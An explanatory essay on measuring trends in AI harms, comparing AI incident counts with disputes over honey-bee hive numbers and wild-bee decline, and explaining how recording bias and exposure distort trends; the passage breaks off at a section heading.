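# Choosing trend indicators for AI harms that survive later dispute

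## What an indicator of AI harm measures and how it comes to be disputed

A trend indicator is a number that people track over time because they believe it reflects something they care about, as road deaths reflect road safety. One widely quoted indicator of harm from artificial intelligence is a yearly count of incidents, meaning events in which an AI system contributed to harm. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the annual statistical survey of the field by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), gives the latest count as 362 incidents for 2025, up from 233 for 2024. The yearly count had stayed under 100 until 2022.

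People draw opposite conclusions from counts of AI incidents. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), a paper on how to evaluate the most capable AI systems, cites the rise from 149 incidents in 2023 to 233 and then 362 as an acceleration of documented harm. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report whose lead author works at an AI insurance company, adds lawsuits and company disclosures to incidents from the same database, then divides the result by an index of AI use. The incident index roughly doubled each year while use grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by over 80% between 2023 and 2025. The report concludes that the technology is becoming more reliable per unit of use. Neither side has miscounted, because the number of incidents people report and how often use goes wrong can move in opposite directions for years.

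### The terms and the count equation

Each organisation that counts AI incidents sets its own definition of *incident*. The AI Incident Database, which supplies the Stanford figure, includes alleged harms and near misses. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly high-income countries, puts near misses in a separate category of "hazards" in its monitor.

*Exposure* is the number of opportunities for a harm to occur, such as miles driven by a driverless car or conversations held by a chatbot. *Harm per exposure*, also called the rate, is the number of harms divided by exposure. *Recording probability* is the chance that a harm that occurs is recorded in the dataset. For a news-based database to record a harm, somebody must notice it, connect it to an AI system and tell a journalist, and somebody else must then pass the article on to the database.

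Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, borrow from epidemiology the point that a raw count mixes all three of these. Written out, it is one line:

**recorded count = exposure × harm per exposure × recording probability**

The first two factors multiplied together give the total harm. Multiplying that by the third gives the count an analyst sees. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) lists what a doubling of reported harms in a year could mean: systems failing more often, better reporting, better detection, or twice as much deployment. Because the factors multiply, the count also doubles if each of the three grows by just 26%.

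An undercount does not by itself distort a trend. If a database catches 2% of harms every year, its totals are fifty times too small but its growth rate is correct. *The Watchtower Imperative* argues that the published figures are severe underestimates, which is very likely true but does not show whether their growth rate is too high or too low. The trend becomes distorted when the probability that a harm is recorded changes. This probability is an average over many kinds of harm, so it can change even if journalists and editors treat each kind as they always have. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that incident reporting favours acute and legally visible events over slow ones such as growing dependence on a chatbot. If harm shifted from the acute kind to the slow kind, the count would fall even though children were no better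 off.

A *proxy* is a quantity that an analyst measures in place of one that nobody can measure directly. No one publishes the total number of times people use AI, so Trout and colleagues built their index from proxies such as ChatGPT's weekly users and companies' spending on access to AI models. Proxies can also stand in for part of the recording probability. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) uses Google search trends as a measure of public attention, to tell a real rise in risk from a burst of press interest. A *baseline* is the period or comparison group against which an analyst judges change. The Stanford count for 2025 is 1.6 times as high against a 2024 baseline and 2.4 times as high against a 2023 baseline.

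### A worked example

Suppose an AI product whose use, safety and press coverage all change between two years. The numbers are invented.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure (uses) | 100 million | 300 million | × 3 |
| Harms per million uses | 10 | 6 | × 0.6 |
| Total harms | 1,000 | 1,800 | × 1.8 |
| Recording probability | 2% | 4% | × 2 |
| Records in the database | 20 | 72 | × 3.6 |

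A campaigner for stricter rules can write that recorded incidents rose 3.6-fold in a single year, and the manufacturer can reply that its product became 40% safer per use. Both statements are true, but a reader who sees only one will be misled. It is also true that harms rose from 1,000 to 1,800, and this figure probably matters most to a hospital or court system that has to deal with those harms. Someone deciding whether to use the product should care more about the rate of harm per use.

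In practice nobody sees the whole table. An outside analyst sees the bottom row and perhaps an estimate of the top one. The obvious repair is to divide records by use, which gives 0.20 records per million uses in year 1 and 0.24 in year 2. That is a rise of 20%, although the true rate fell by 40%. Dividing by use removes exposure from the equation and leaves the recording probability in, and here the probability doubled. (Which measure of use belongs in the denominator is a separate problem, and a hard one.)

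Mengesha and colleagues' own case study shows much the same pattern. They estimated that, in the United States, chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, in 2.4 million conversations with users seeking support in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Over the same period, the total number of conversations in which users sought that kind of support rose from about 4 million to 12 million. So the total harm grew while the harm per conversation fell by a little under half. The estimate takes OpenAI's published share of users who show signs of suicidal planning, and its scores for how well its models respond, and applies both to every chatbot on the market. If other companies' products improved more slowly than OpenAI's, the true fall in harm per conversation was smaller.

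*Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) states that technology companies' products are "broadly getting safer through time". McGregor founded the AI Incident Database, whose rising count other people cite as evidence of growing danger. The statement is consistent with that rising count if "safer" refers to the rate of incidents. McGregor also co-authored the insurance report and the chatbot study, so the three sources should not count as independent evidence.

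### Who publishes the figures

Two public databases supply most of the headline counts. Volunteers send the AI Incident Database mainly news articles, and human editors check them and merge reports about the same event. It held 1,460 incidents when Mengesha and colleagues described it in 2026. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software to collect news in many languages and language models to sort it, and it held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards at the same time. Its incident total is more than six times as large because the two databases collect and define their material differently, which is a good reason not to read either total as the amount of harm in the world. Other publishers often repeat these series. Our World in Data's *Annual reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2026) republishes the Stanford series, which itself comes from the AI Incident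 Database, so the three are not independent sources.

Regulators also collect reports, but so far the public sees little of them. Road safety is the exception. US rules require crash reports for automated vehicles, and Santoro treats driving as the one domain where both the harms and the miles are observable. California requires developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but the public cannot obtain those reports through records requests (CalMatters, 2025). Anonymised yearly summaries are due by January 1, 2027 (National Law Review). In the European Union, the Commission's AI Office will receive some reports of serious incidents (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus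 on AI has been published*).

Companies publish counts of the accounts they banned, the content they removed, and the suspected child abuse material they reported to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US body that receives such reports. Police figures include the yearly reports of the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which takes complaints from victims of online fraud. All of these figures depend on how hard somebody looked for violations or how many victims came forward. Trout and colleagues note that a company that spends more on detection finds more violations, and that its figures mix harms that happened with harms it prevented. Companies are unlikely to disclose more soon because, as McGregor points out, a written record of harm is what a plaintiff's lawyer would want to find.

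### Cherry-picking, reversal and surviving a dispute

People who challenge a trend tend to make one of two accusations, which call for different answers. One is *cherry-picking*, which means choosing the metric, period or subset because of the answer it gives. The figures chosen can all be accurate, so the answer is to put back the ones left out. For example, a writer could use the Stanford chapter to alarm readers by quoting the OECD monitor's record 435 incidents in January 2026 and omitting the six-month average of 326. The same chapter could be used to reassure them, because its survey of businesses found that the share reporting any AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025. That would leave out the rise from 30% to 50% in the share of affected businesses that had three to five incidents. A writer can also choose which kinds of harm to report. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*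 (Booth, 2026) found that reports of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination fell in 2025, while reports of malicious use had grown eightfold since 2022.

A *reversal* is a change in the direction of a reported trend after correction or re-analysis, and it can happen even to an honest analyst who did not cherry-pick. In the worked example, an analyst who used records per million uses to estimate the rate of harm would report a 20% rise, but correcting for the doubled recording probability would turn that into a 40% fall in the same quantity. Moving from total harms to harms per use is not a reversal, because the 1.8-fold rise in the first and the 40% fall in the second are both correct. Arguments about AI harm often treat this kind of difference as a reversal, and each side claims to have refuted the other. The dispute over bees is partly similar, since managed hives increased while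 surveys showed wild bees declining.

From here on, an indicator survives dispute if its direction holds under reasonable changes of method and if those who base a claim on it state whether the claim is about records, total harm, or harm per exposure.

Trout and colleagues tested the first condition. They recalculated their incident-to-use ratio 45 times, leaving out one or two of the underlying data series each time, and it fell in 44 of them. It rose only when they dropped both the AI Incident Database and the lawsuits, which left only company disclosures, with little data for 2023. They attribute the rise partly to that gap. This is good evidence that no single series drives the result, but weaker evidence that AI use became safer, because every version still counts only recorded events. The ratio ended at about a fifth of its 2023 level. If the true rate had not changed, the same decline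 would appear if the probability of an incident being recorded had fallen to a fifth of what it was. That probability seems unlikely to have dropped so steeply in two years while journalists were covering AI more and more, but Trout and colleagues suspect that underreporting to the incident database is growing, and nobody has measured by how much.

Mengesha and colleagues also tested their chatbot result by letting each estimate vary within a rough margin of error and counting how often each conclusion came out. Exposure grew while the rate of harm fell in 59% of runs, the rate rose in 10%, and 32% were too close to call. It is therefore more likely than not that harm per conversation fell.

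By the same check, the Stanford headline is solid as a statement about records. The AI Incident Database logged 362 incidents for 2025 and 233 for 2024, though these figures may change because its editors keep adding cases to past years. A conclusion about total harm also depends on the probability that an incident is recorded. The count rose by 55%, so total harm was flat or falling only if that probability rose by at least 55% in the same year. It probably did rise, since Daniel Atherton, an editor at the database, told Booth that the increase partly reflects closer media scrutiny. The two sides would still have to settle how much it rose, which they can't determine from the count alone. The headline doesn't support any conclusion about harm per use without a figure for use.

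## Why hive counts and wild-bee surveys gave different answers

People have argued about bee numbers for longer than they have argued about AI incidents, and with far more data. In 2006 American beekeepers began to report colonies that had lost most of their adult bees but still had their queen and food stores. Many newspapers took this as a sign that bees in general were disappearing. Sceptics replied that the number of beehives was rising, which was true worldwide. Much of the disagreement since then comes from using the word "bees" for both the western honey bee, which people farm, and some 20,000 other species, nearly all of them wild.

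### Managed hives and the demand for pollination

A managed hive is a colony that a beekeeper owns and houses. In *The global stock of domesticated honey bees is growing slower*, Aizen and Harder (2009) analysed data from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and found that the world's managed hives had increased by about 45% in half a century. They attributed the growth to economics rather than biology. Over the same period, the fraction of agriculture that depends on animal pollination grew by more than 300%, so the number of hives per unit of dependence fell by almost two thirds. A reader could find the paper reassuring or alarming, depending on whether they looked at the hive count or the ratio.

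Aizen, Basu and colleagues (2023), in *Sustainable Use and Conservation of Invertebrate Pollinators*, a study for the FAO, put the rise in hives at about 80% over 60 years, with a rise of 300% in Asia. Their figure for demand is much lower than the one from 2009. Crops that depend on pollinators took up 19.4% of the agricultural area in 1961 and 32.8% in 2016, a rise of about 70%. By that yardstick hives have roughly kept pace. Marcelo Aizen worked on both studies, so the difference comes from the choice of measure and not from a quarrel between camps. (A share of land also leaves out the growth of farmland as a whole, so it understates demand.)

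The world total also hides differences between countries. In *Are bees booming or dying off?*, the data scientist Hannah Ritchie notes that the United States has fewer beehives than it had 50 years ago. US hive numbers have grown since 2007 but fallen since the 1970s, so the reported trend depends on the starting year.

### The American census of 2022

Every five years, the US Department of Agriculture's National Agricultural Statistics Service tries to count everything on the country's farms. Its *2022 Census of Agriculture* reported a record 3,800,015 honey bee colonies, up 32.1% from 2,876,496 in 2017.

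Published figures for the increase differ. U.S. Right to Know's *Are the bees OK or not?* gave 35%, which is roughly the result of rounding the 2017 count down to 2.8 million. The American Honey Producers Association gave 25% in an April 2024 statement, which Bee Culture published as *USDA NASS 2022 Ag Census Sparks Debate Over Honey Bee Population Reporting*. That number may have come from dividing the increase by the 2022 count instead of the 2017 count, which yields 24%. Axios (2024) reported a "big comeback" and national growth of more than 21%. That figure is correct for the number of farms with bees, which rose from 60,650 to 73,496, but too low for the number of hives.

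The honey producers' more serious complaint, beyond the arithmetic, was that the census disagreed with NASS's own annual surveys, which put the number of colonies between 2.5 and 2.9 million. USDA NASS's *Honey Bee Colonies* (2023) provides the closest comparison in time, with 2.68 million colonies on January 1, 2023, just after NASS sent out the census forms. The census figure is 1.12 million higher, a gap of 42%. NASS puts a 95% range of 3.4 to 4.1 million around its census count, so random error does not explain the gap.

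One proposed cause is that the annual surveys leave out operations with fewer than five colonies, while the census includes them. This can explain only a small part of the gap. If all 73,496 farms with bees had kept four colonies each, they would have held 294,000, about a quarter of the missing colonies. The honey producers cite a beekeepers' survey in which hobbyists made up about 95% of beekeepers but managed only 7% of colonies.

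A *Washington Post* column reprinted in the Bend Bulletin as *One source shows a bee boom; another reports a decline* (2024) examined another cause, the definition of a farm. Since 1975 the USDA has counted any plot of land with at least $1,000 in annual agricultural sales as a farm, so as prices rise, more hobbyists become farmers without adding a hive. The column also traced a boom in small operations to Texas. Since 2012, owners of 5 to 20 acres there have been able to get a farmer's tax break by keeping bees for five years, and a typical county requires six hives on the first five acres. One company near Dallas runs 1,500 hives for 170 such landowners. Texas now has more bee operations than the bottom 21 states combined but ranks sixth in colonies. The tax break therefore explains much of the rise in the number of farms with bees but little of the rise in the number of colonies.

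The honey producers suspect double counting. Commercial beekeepers truck their hives around the country, and the association believes the census picks up farms that merely host them. If a landowner and a beekeeper both report the same hives, the total is too high. A colony might spend the winter in Mississippi, pollinate Californian almonds in February and make honey in North Dakota in summer. NASS counted 75,000 colonies in North Dakota on January 1, 2022 and 495,000 on July 1.

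The census's honey figures offer a rough test of that idea. Farms reported 182.5 million pounds of honey for 2022, while USDA NASS's annual report, *Honey* (2023), gives 125 million pounds for that year. The census is 46% higher on honey and 42% higher on colonies. A landowner who hosts somebody else's hives has no honey to report, so double counting of this kind should inflate the colony count but not the honey total. The similar gaps suggest instead that the cause is the statistical adjustments, or real beekeepers whom the annual surveys miss.

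The adjustments are necessary because many farmers do not answer the census. The overall response rate was 61%, down from 71% in 2017. NASS compensates by giving more weight to the farms that reply, so a business in Ohio with ten colonies may stand for several similar ones nearby. If beekeepers are more likely to answer than other farmers and the weights do not allow for it, the census will overcount colonies. Nobody outside the agency can check this, because NASS does not publish a response rate for farms with colonies. The honey producers say the annual surveys have "more robust and reliable participation" than the census, but according to U.S. Right to Know, only 55.5% of honey producers answered the annual honey survey.

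The 2017 census counted 2.88 million colonies, which was within the range of the annual surveys. A fixed difference in definition, such as the five-colony cutoff, would have separated the two sources in 2017 as well as in 2022. The gap must therefore come from something that changed between those years. The response rate changed, and the number of small operations that the USDA managed to find probably did too.

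Demand for pollination also suggests that the boom may have been real. Growers have more than doubled the country's almond acreage since 2007, and almond pollination uses most of the honey bee colonies in the United States each year. The *Post* column concluded from this that the country probably did have a record number of honey bees. The honey producers disagreed. They argued that with so much money on offer, beekeepers would have expanded if they could, but the supply of colonies for commercial pollination had barely grown in a decade.

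On balance, the 32% rise is not safe to use as a trend. The annual colony survey, which covers only operations with five or more colonies, shows little change, from 2.90 million colonies in January 2021 (USDA NASS, *Honey Bee Colonies*, 2022) to 2.81 million in January 2026 (2026 edition). NASS attributes the difference between its sources to the populations they cover and their statistical adjustments, but does not say which source is more accurate.

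### Heavy losses and a steady stock

American beekeepers lose between 30% and 50% of their colonies each year, according to the honey producers. They also make new colonies, which prevents the collapse within a few years that the loss figure alone would suggest. They divide a strong hive in two and give a queen to the half without one, or they buy bees.

A beekeeper with 100 colonies who loses 40 can return to 100 by splitting 40 of the 60 survivors. The number of new colonies needed per survivor grows faster than the loss rate. A beekeeper who loses a share *L* of the colonies needs *L* / (1 − *L*) new ones for each survivor: two thirds at a loss of 40%, one at 50%, and one and a quarter at 55.6%, the loss that beekeepers reported for 2024–25.

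NASS asks beekeepers every quarter how many colonies they lost and how many they added. Adding up the quarters gives total losses and additions.

| Operations with five or more colonies | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Colonies on January 1 | 2.88 million | 2.64 million |
| Lost during the year | 1.39 million | 1.31 million |
| Added during the year | 1.26 million | 1.45 million |
| Expected on the next January 1 | 2.75 million | 2.79 million |
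| Counted on the next January 1 | 2.68 million | 2.81 million |

In both 2022 and 2025, beekeepers lost nearly half as many colonies as they had started with, but the stock fell by 7% in 2022 and rose by 6% in 2025. Most of the difference came from how many colonies beekeepers added, which depends on money and labour as well as on the health of bees. Lance Honig of NASS told RFD-TV, the farming channel behind *Bees Are Back!*, that beekeepers normally keep losing and replacing about a tenth of their colonies.

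The loss rate also depends on who calculates it. Williams (2026), in *U.S. Beekeeping Survey Releases Annual Colony Loss Estimates*, reported a loss of 39.9% between April 2025 and April 2026, after 55.6% and 55.1% in the two years before. Over almost the same twelve months, the losses in the NASS quarterly figures add up to about 50% of the opening stock. This overstates the loss rate because it counts colonies that beekeepers created and lost within the year, which the opening stock excludes. The two surveys also reach different beekeepers. Neither rate is wrong, but a writer who compared the Beekeeping Survey's earlier 55.6% with the 50% from NASS would report a much smaller improvement than the Beekeeping Survey found.

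Even when the stock is steady, a high loss rate means something is going badly. Steven Coy, president of the honey producers' association, puts an acceptable loss at 15–20% and calls the present rate "a crisis in slow motion". Replacement also has limits, and the number of honey-producing colonies fell from about 2.6 million before the two record years to 2.4 million in 2025. USDA NASS's *Honey* (2026) shows that honey-producing colonies fell 7% in 2025, while the agency's colony survey shows that the stock rose 6% from the start to the end of that year. The honey report counts colonies that yielded honey at some point in the season, and the colony survey counts hives on a single day in winter.

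### Wild bees

Wild bees have no owners to keep count of them, so researchers rely on dated museum specimens and naturalists' sightings that place a species at a location. Zattara and Aizen (2021) used the largest collection of these records, the Global Biodiversity Information Facility, to count the bee species recorded worldwide in a given period. According to a summary by Aizen and colleagues, about 25% fewer species were recorded between 2006 and 2015 than in the period before the 1990s. The number fell on every continent except Oceania.

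This is a count of the species that people recorded, so it depends partly on how likely each species was to be recorded. *Leveraging local species data, a global database, and an occupancy model*, a study of bees and the plants they visit, warns that such records were not collected under a common design and carry their collectors' biases. If specialists who hunted for rare bees gave way to members of the public who photograph common ones, the number of recorded species would fall even if every species survived. On the other hand, Ritchie points out that the total number of records grew while the number of species in them shrank, and more records should normally include more species. The finding is decent evidence that wild bees have declined, but it does not mean that a quarter of bee species have gone, and the share that have become scarce could be well above or below 25%.

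A European analysis published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in October 2026 looked at where each species occurs. According to EconoTimes' *Most European Wild Bee Species With Measured Trends Declined Locally* (2026), the researchers used more than four million records of bees and hover flies from 1921 to 2020 to estimate each species' occupancy, the chance of finding it at a particular site. Occupancy fell for most bee species. Tierwelt's *Wildbienen in Europa* (2026) reports a 34% loss of distribution over a hundred years. Yet the number of species in each region changed little across much of Europe, and the number of bee species in the Alps recently rose.

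These results are compatible because a species stays on a region's list until it disappears from its last site. A bee that once lived at 100 sites and now lives at 66 has lost about a third of its range but still counts as one species. People could use the same paper to reassure the public by quoting the regional lists or to alarm it by quoting occupancy. Occupancy gives the earlier warning, but the researchers could estimate it for only about 40% of species, mostly the more common ones, so the trend largely omits the rare bees, which conservationists worry about most.

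National studies disagree about how much has changed and when. In the Netherlands, *Assessing species richness trends* corrected for species that observers miss and found a clear fall in the number of bumblebee species since 1945. For other bees, it found small declines that were not clearly different from zero. British researchers who compared the same sites 33 years apart found losses of 10% to 30% at most of them, but gave no margins of error. According to the review *Three years of banning neonicotinoid insecticides based on sub-lethal effects*, which draws on British and Dutch records, the steepest losses of species came between 1950 and 1970, with hardly any between 1990 and 2009. Zattara and Aizen, by contrast, found that the worldwide decline sped up in the 1990s. Both may be right, since intensive farming reached different places at different times, but an analyst who starts a British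 series in 1990 will find almost no loss of species.

Assessments of extinction risk combine trends like these with expert judgement. Aizen and colleagues report that nearly a quarter of the bumblebee species assessed for the international Red List are threatened. The share is 12.5% in South America, 21% in Europe, 26% in North America and 45.5% in Mesoamerica. Asia, which has the most bumblebee species, had no completed assessment. The entomologist Eliza Grames told the *Post* that about 40% of North America's 4,000 native bees are vulnerable to extinction and that pollinators are probably declining by 1 to 2% a year. The pooled insect studies behind such rates are disputed.

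Most of the world's bees live where few people record them. *Estimating global bee species richness and taxonomic gaps*, a 2026 statistical study, estimates that there are 24,705 to 26,164 or more bee species, at least 18% more than scientists have described, with many of the unknown ones in Asia, Africa and the Americas. The dataset in *A curated and integrated dataset for exploring global bee-plant interactions* includes only 8% of Asia's 6,100 described species. Standardised monitoring schemes, which would replace chance records with repeated visits to the same sites, are too recent to supply a long trend. Wild bees are very likely declining across much of Europe and North America, but there is too little evidence to say whether they are declining in most other places.

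Hive counts cannot fill this gap. Grames compared using them to celebrating the state of birds because there is "a huge biomass of chickens". Hive counts may even mislead, because honey bees compete with wild bees for nectar and pollen and can pass diseases to them, so adding hives to a region may reduce its wild bees.

### Crop yield lost to poor pollination

Farmers care more about whether their crops set fruit than about how many bees there are, and researchers can measure fruit set directly. They leave some plants to whatever insects visit, add pollen by hand to others, and compare the yields. If the hand-pollinated plants produce more, the crop was short of pollination. Catarina Siopa and colleagues gathered 790 such comparisons, from 165 studies of 86 crops between 1950 and 2019, and published the result in PNAS in June 2026.

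Courthouse News' *Managed honeybees might be masking a global pollination crisis* reports that the average shortfall in yield fell from roughly 73% before the 1980s to about 26% in the 2010s. The improvement appeared only in fields with managed pollinators, mostly honey bees. In the other fields the shortfall stayed near 35%. The share of fields with managed pollinators hardly changed, so Siopa and colleagues think farmers became better at using them, for instance by putting hives in better places and keeping colonies healthier.

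The earliest figure, 73%, is somewhat doubtful. About 42% of the fields in the sample had managed pollinators. If those fields had produced nothing before the 1980s while the rest lost 35%, the average loss would have been about 62%, still below 73%. The early studies probably covered an unusual mix of crops and fields. Anna Traveset, one of three specialists commenting in Science Media Centre Spain's *Agricultural production losses due to insufficient pollination have decreased thanks to honeybees* (2026), noted that Siopa and colleagues had confirmed their findings with sensitivity analyses and simulations, so the direction of the trend is more trustworthy than its size. Luis Navarro, a botanist at the University of Vigo, pointed out that farms that manage their pollinators also tend to have better crop varieties and methods, and that the study did not separate these from the effect of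 the bees.

Siopa and colleagues warn that the flat line in fields without managed bees "should not be interpreted as evidence of absence of pollinator decline", because the remaining wild insects may be making up for the missing ones. Yield depends on the number of useful visits to a flower, and a few common species can supply those visits after rarer ones have gone.

A pollination shortfall can also remain large while it is falling. *Lack of pollinators limits worldwide food production, crop yield analysis finds* (2024) reports on a study of more than 1,500 fields on six continents, in which a third to two thirds of farms had fields that yielded less than they should because they had too few pollinators. This does not conflict with the trend that Siopa and colleagues describe, because it measures the shortfall at only one time.

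Adding hives also does not replace wild bees one for one. AGRI4POL (2026), a European research project, described a two-year experiment at 35 sites in the northern Great Plains, where a visit from a wild pollinator produced 1.01 seeds on average and a visit from a honey bee produced 0.79. Many hives are in the wrong place or too weak to help. *Economic Value, Relative Vulnerability and Honeybee Colony Supply–Demand Imbalance in Chinese Agriculture* assumes that only 60% of China's colonies are available to crops, and recommends measuring the actual percentage.

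### Who quoted which figure

In March 2015 Beth Roden, an executive at Bayer, wrote in a newsletter for government officials and others that "the buzz for bees continues to be positive", since the number of US honey bee colonies had increased by 4%. Bayer makes neonicotinoids, a class of insecticides that many studies link to harm in bees. The 4% figure, from the USDA, could not show whether insecticides were killing colonies, because beekeepers replace the colonies they lose. U.S. Right to Know, a campaign group that investigates the food and chemical industries, obtained the newsletter through a public records request.

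The Genetic Literacy Project's *Defying critics, US honeybee population continues five-year surge to record high* (2024) reused the *Post* column's text on the census under a more combative headline. In 2021, the same website had presented a study of managed pollinators as a challenge to the "bee apocalypse narrative". The study was more careful, describing seven decades of growth in managed colonies worldwide "despite high overwinter colony losses" without addressing the cause.

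Beekeepers quote the loss rate, and they too have something at stake. Chris Hiatt, then president of the honey producers' association, told U.S. Right to Know that the census figure "hurts our argument on Capitol Hill for more money on honeybee research". This explains why beekeepers examined the census count of 3.8 million so closely, but several of the association's criticisms are still valid. Conservationists prefer the wild-bee surveys because people who believe that bees are flourishing are harder to interest in meadows and pesticide rules.

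Aizen co-wrote the studies of rising hive counts, vanishing wild species and shrinking yield losses. People on opposite sides have been quoting the same researcher, whose position has not changed. Because he worked on all three studies, they are not fully independent evidence.

### Four quantities and their AI counterparts

The number of managed hives, the rate at which colonies die, the diversity of wild bees and the amount of pollination crops receive can each rise or fall without the others. Nobody can check a claim that "bees" are doing well or badly without knowing which of these it refers to.

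The number of hives corresponds to the amount of AI in use, which grows when using it is profitable and is a poor measure of safety. The colony loss rate corresponds to harm per exposure, such as the share of a chatbot's conversations that end badly. Wild-bee diversity corresponds to the condition of people whom no company or regulator monitors, such as children who slowly come to depend on a chatbot. Outsiders learn about these people mostly by chance. Pollination service corresponds to how well people are protected in the end, such as how much money they keep after fraudsters use AI to attack them and banks use it to block the attacks.

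The analogy fails most seriously over replacement. A beekeeper who loses 40 colonies and makes 40 new ones has as many as before, apart from the cost. No number of safe conversations makes up for a death to which a chatbot contributed, so the total harm matters even when the rate is falling. The yield studies also have no close equivalent in AI, because nobody can add the missing protection by hand to half of a population and compare the results. A beekeeper can open a hive to see whether the colony is alive, but an editor at an incident database has to judge from a news article whether an AI system contributed to the harm.

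## How large pooled datasets can give the wrong trend

Zattara and Aizen based their worldwide count of bee species on the Global Biodiversity Information Facility (GBIF), which now holds more than 3 billion records of plants, animals and other organisms. Most of its pollinator records come from a few countries where many people look for insects. Rahimi and Jung (2025), in *Investigating the Spatial Biases and Temporal Trends in Insect Pollinator Occurrence Data*, counted 342,435 bee records in the United States and 121,076 in Germany, but very few in northern Africa or central Asia.

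They counted only one record per location for each family of bees, which discarded about four fifths of the bee records. The rule suits a map of where people have looked, but an analyst who applied it before estimating a trend would reduce a site surveyed for 40 years to a single record per family.

### Why more records do not cure a biased record

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for how far the average of a dataset lies from the average of the whole population:

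**error of the sample mean = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ**

Here *f* is the share of the population in the dataset, and σ (sigma) is the standard deviation, which measures how much the value varies from case to case. The remaining term, ρ (rho), is the correlation between a case's value and whether the case is in the dataset. It is zero if the value makes no difference to a case's chance of being included, and positive if cases with high values are more likely to be included.

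The formula follows from two steps of algebra. The average of the recorded cases minus the average of all cases equals the covariance between recording and value, divided by *f*. That covariance is ρ times the standard deviations of recording and value, and because recording is a yes-or-no variable, its standard deviation is √(f(1 − f)). The formula therefore holds however people collected the data, as long as the recorded values are correct.

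Suppose people have 10 million interactions with an AI product each year, 1% of them are harmful, and a dataset captures 1% of all interactions. Then √((1 − f) / f) is 9.95 and σ is 0.0995. Multiplying them gives 0.99, so the error is almost equal to ρ. The table shows what happens if ρ doubles while the harm rate stays at 1%.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True share of harmful interactions | 1% | 1% |
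| Records in the dataset | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| ρ | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| Chance that a harmful interaction enters | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| Chance that a harmless interaction enters | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Harmful records | 1,495 | 1,990 |
| Estimated share of harmful interactions | 1.5% | 2.0% |

The estimate rises by a third although the product did not change. The correlations of 0.005 and 0.010, which most researchers would treat as zero, mean that harmful interactions were first 1.5 times and then twice as likely as harmless ones to enter the dataset. A new reporting button or a few months of press attention could easily cause a change of that size.

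A random sample of 100,000 interactions would give an estimate between 0.94% and 1.06% about 95% of the time. An analyst who mistook the biased records for a random sample would calculate a range of 1.42% to 1.57% for year 1 and 1.90% to 2.08% for year 2. Neither range contains the true value, and the gap between them would look like conclusive evidence that harm had increased.

Meng expresses the damage as an effective sample size, the size of a random sample with the same mean squared error. For the invented product, it is about 400 in year 1 and 100 in year 2. Meng's own example, which has the same *f* and size of ρ as year 1, uses survey data from the 2016 US presidential election. The data suggested a ρ of about −0.005 for people saying they would vote for Donald Trump. With that ρ, an estimate from 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people, would be no more accurate than one from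 a random sample of about 400.

Collecting more records of the same kind does not correct the bias. If the dataset grew to cover 4% of interactions and harmful ones were still 1.5 times as likely to enter, the estimate would still be wrong at 1.5%, but its margin of error would halve. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) applies Meng's framework to a poll on the 2024 US presidential election and derives the same effect for close races. If the bias and the share of voters polled stay constant, the gap between the poll and the result, measured in the poll's standard errors, grows with the square root of the sample size.

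Nobody can calculate ρ from the dataset alone, because it contains no unrecorded cases to compare with the recorded ones. Meng could estimate it for Trump voters because the election supplied the true result. Statisticians call such data a *non-probability sample*, meaning that nobody knows each case's chance of being included. They often weight these samples to match the population on traits such as age. The review *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) notes that the standard calculation of effective sample size accounts for the extra variance from uneven weights but not for the selection bias that remains after weighting.

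### When a bias cancels out of a trend

A constant bias, like a constant undercount, distorts a trend less than it distorts a level. Reinhart and Tibshirani used this argument to defend a large survey they ran during the COVID-19 pandemic. Facebook invited a random sample of its users every day, and about 250,000 people a week answered in the United States. Bradley and colleagues (2021) found that the survey overestimated vaccination so badly that a week's answers were no more informative than a random sample of 20 people. In *Big data, big problems*, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021) agreed that the level was too high, but replied that they had designed the survey to detect changes, which it could do "provided the biases do not change or only change slowly over time".

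Their evidence is that in most states the survey's estimates and the official vaccination rates had a rank correlation over time above 0.8, where 1 means that both series put the dates in the same order. This is a weak test, because the share of people who have ever had a vaccine almost never falls. Any survey whose estimates also kept rising would score well, even if they rose at the wrong speed. Bradley and colleagues found that this survey's estimates rose too fast.

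Both findings can be correct even if the bias never changed. Suppose vaccinated people are always 1.5 times as likely to answer as unvaccinated people. A true rise in vaccination from 10% to 50% then appears as a rise from 14% to 60%. The direction is right, but the increase is 46 points instead of 40. A steady bias has almost no effect on the measured growth rate of something rare, such as harmful interactions, but a larger effect if the thing measured is common.

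Reinhart and Tibshirani's stronger point is that a dataset can be poor for one purpose and good for another. By the summer of 2021, an analyst would have needed a random sample of 15,000 to 20,000 people to rank the states by vaccination rate as accurately as their survey did. They also stress, as Bradley and colleagues had acknowledged, that ρ can rise without any change in how people enter a sample. In the invented dataset that grew from 1% to 4% coverage, for example, ρ doubled to 0.010, while harmful interactions remained 1.5 times as likely to enter as harmless ones and the estimate stayed at 1.5%. For a trend, it therefore matters more whether the chance of recording a harmful case has changed relative to the chance of recording a harmless one. If it has, the bias does not cancel when periods are compared, and nobody can separate the false part of the trend from the real part without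 information from outside the dataset.

### The InsectChange dispute

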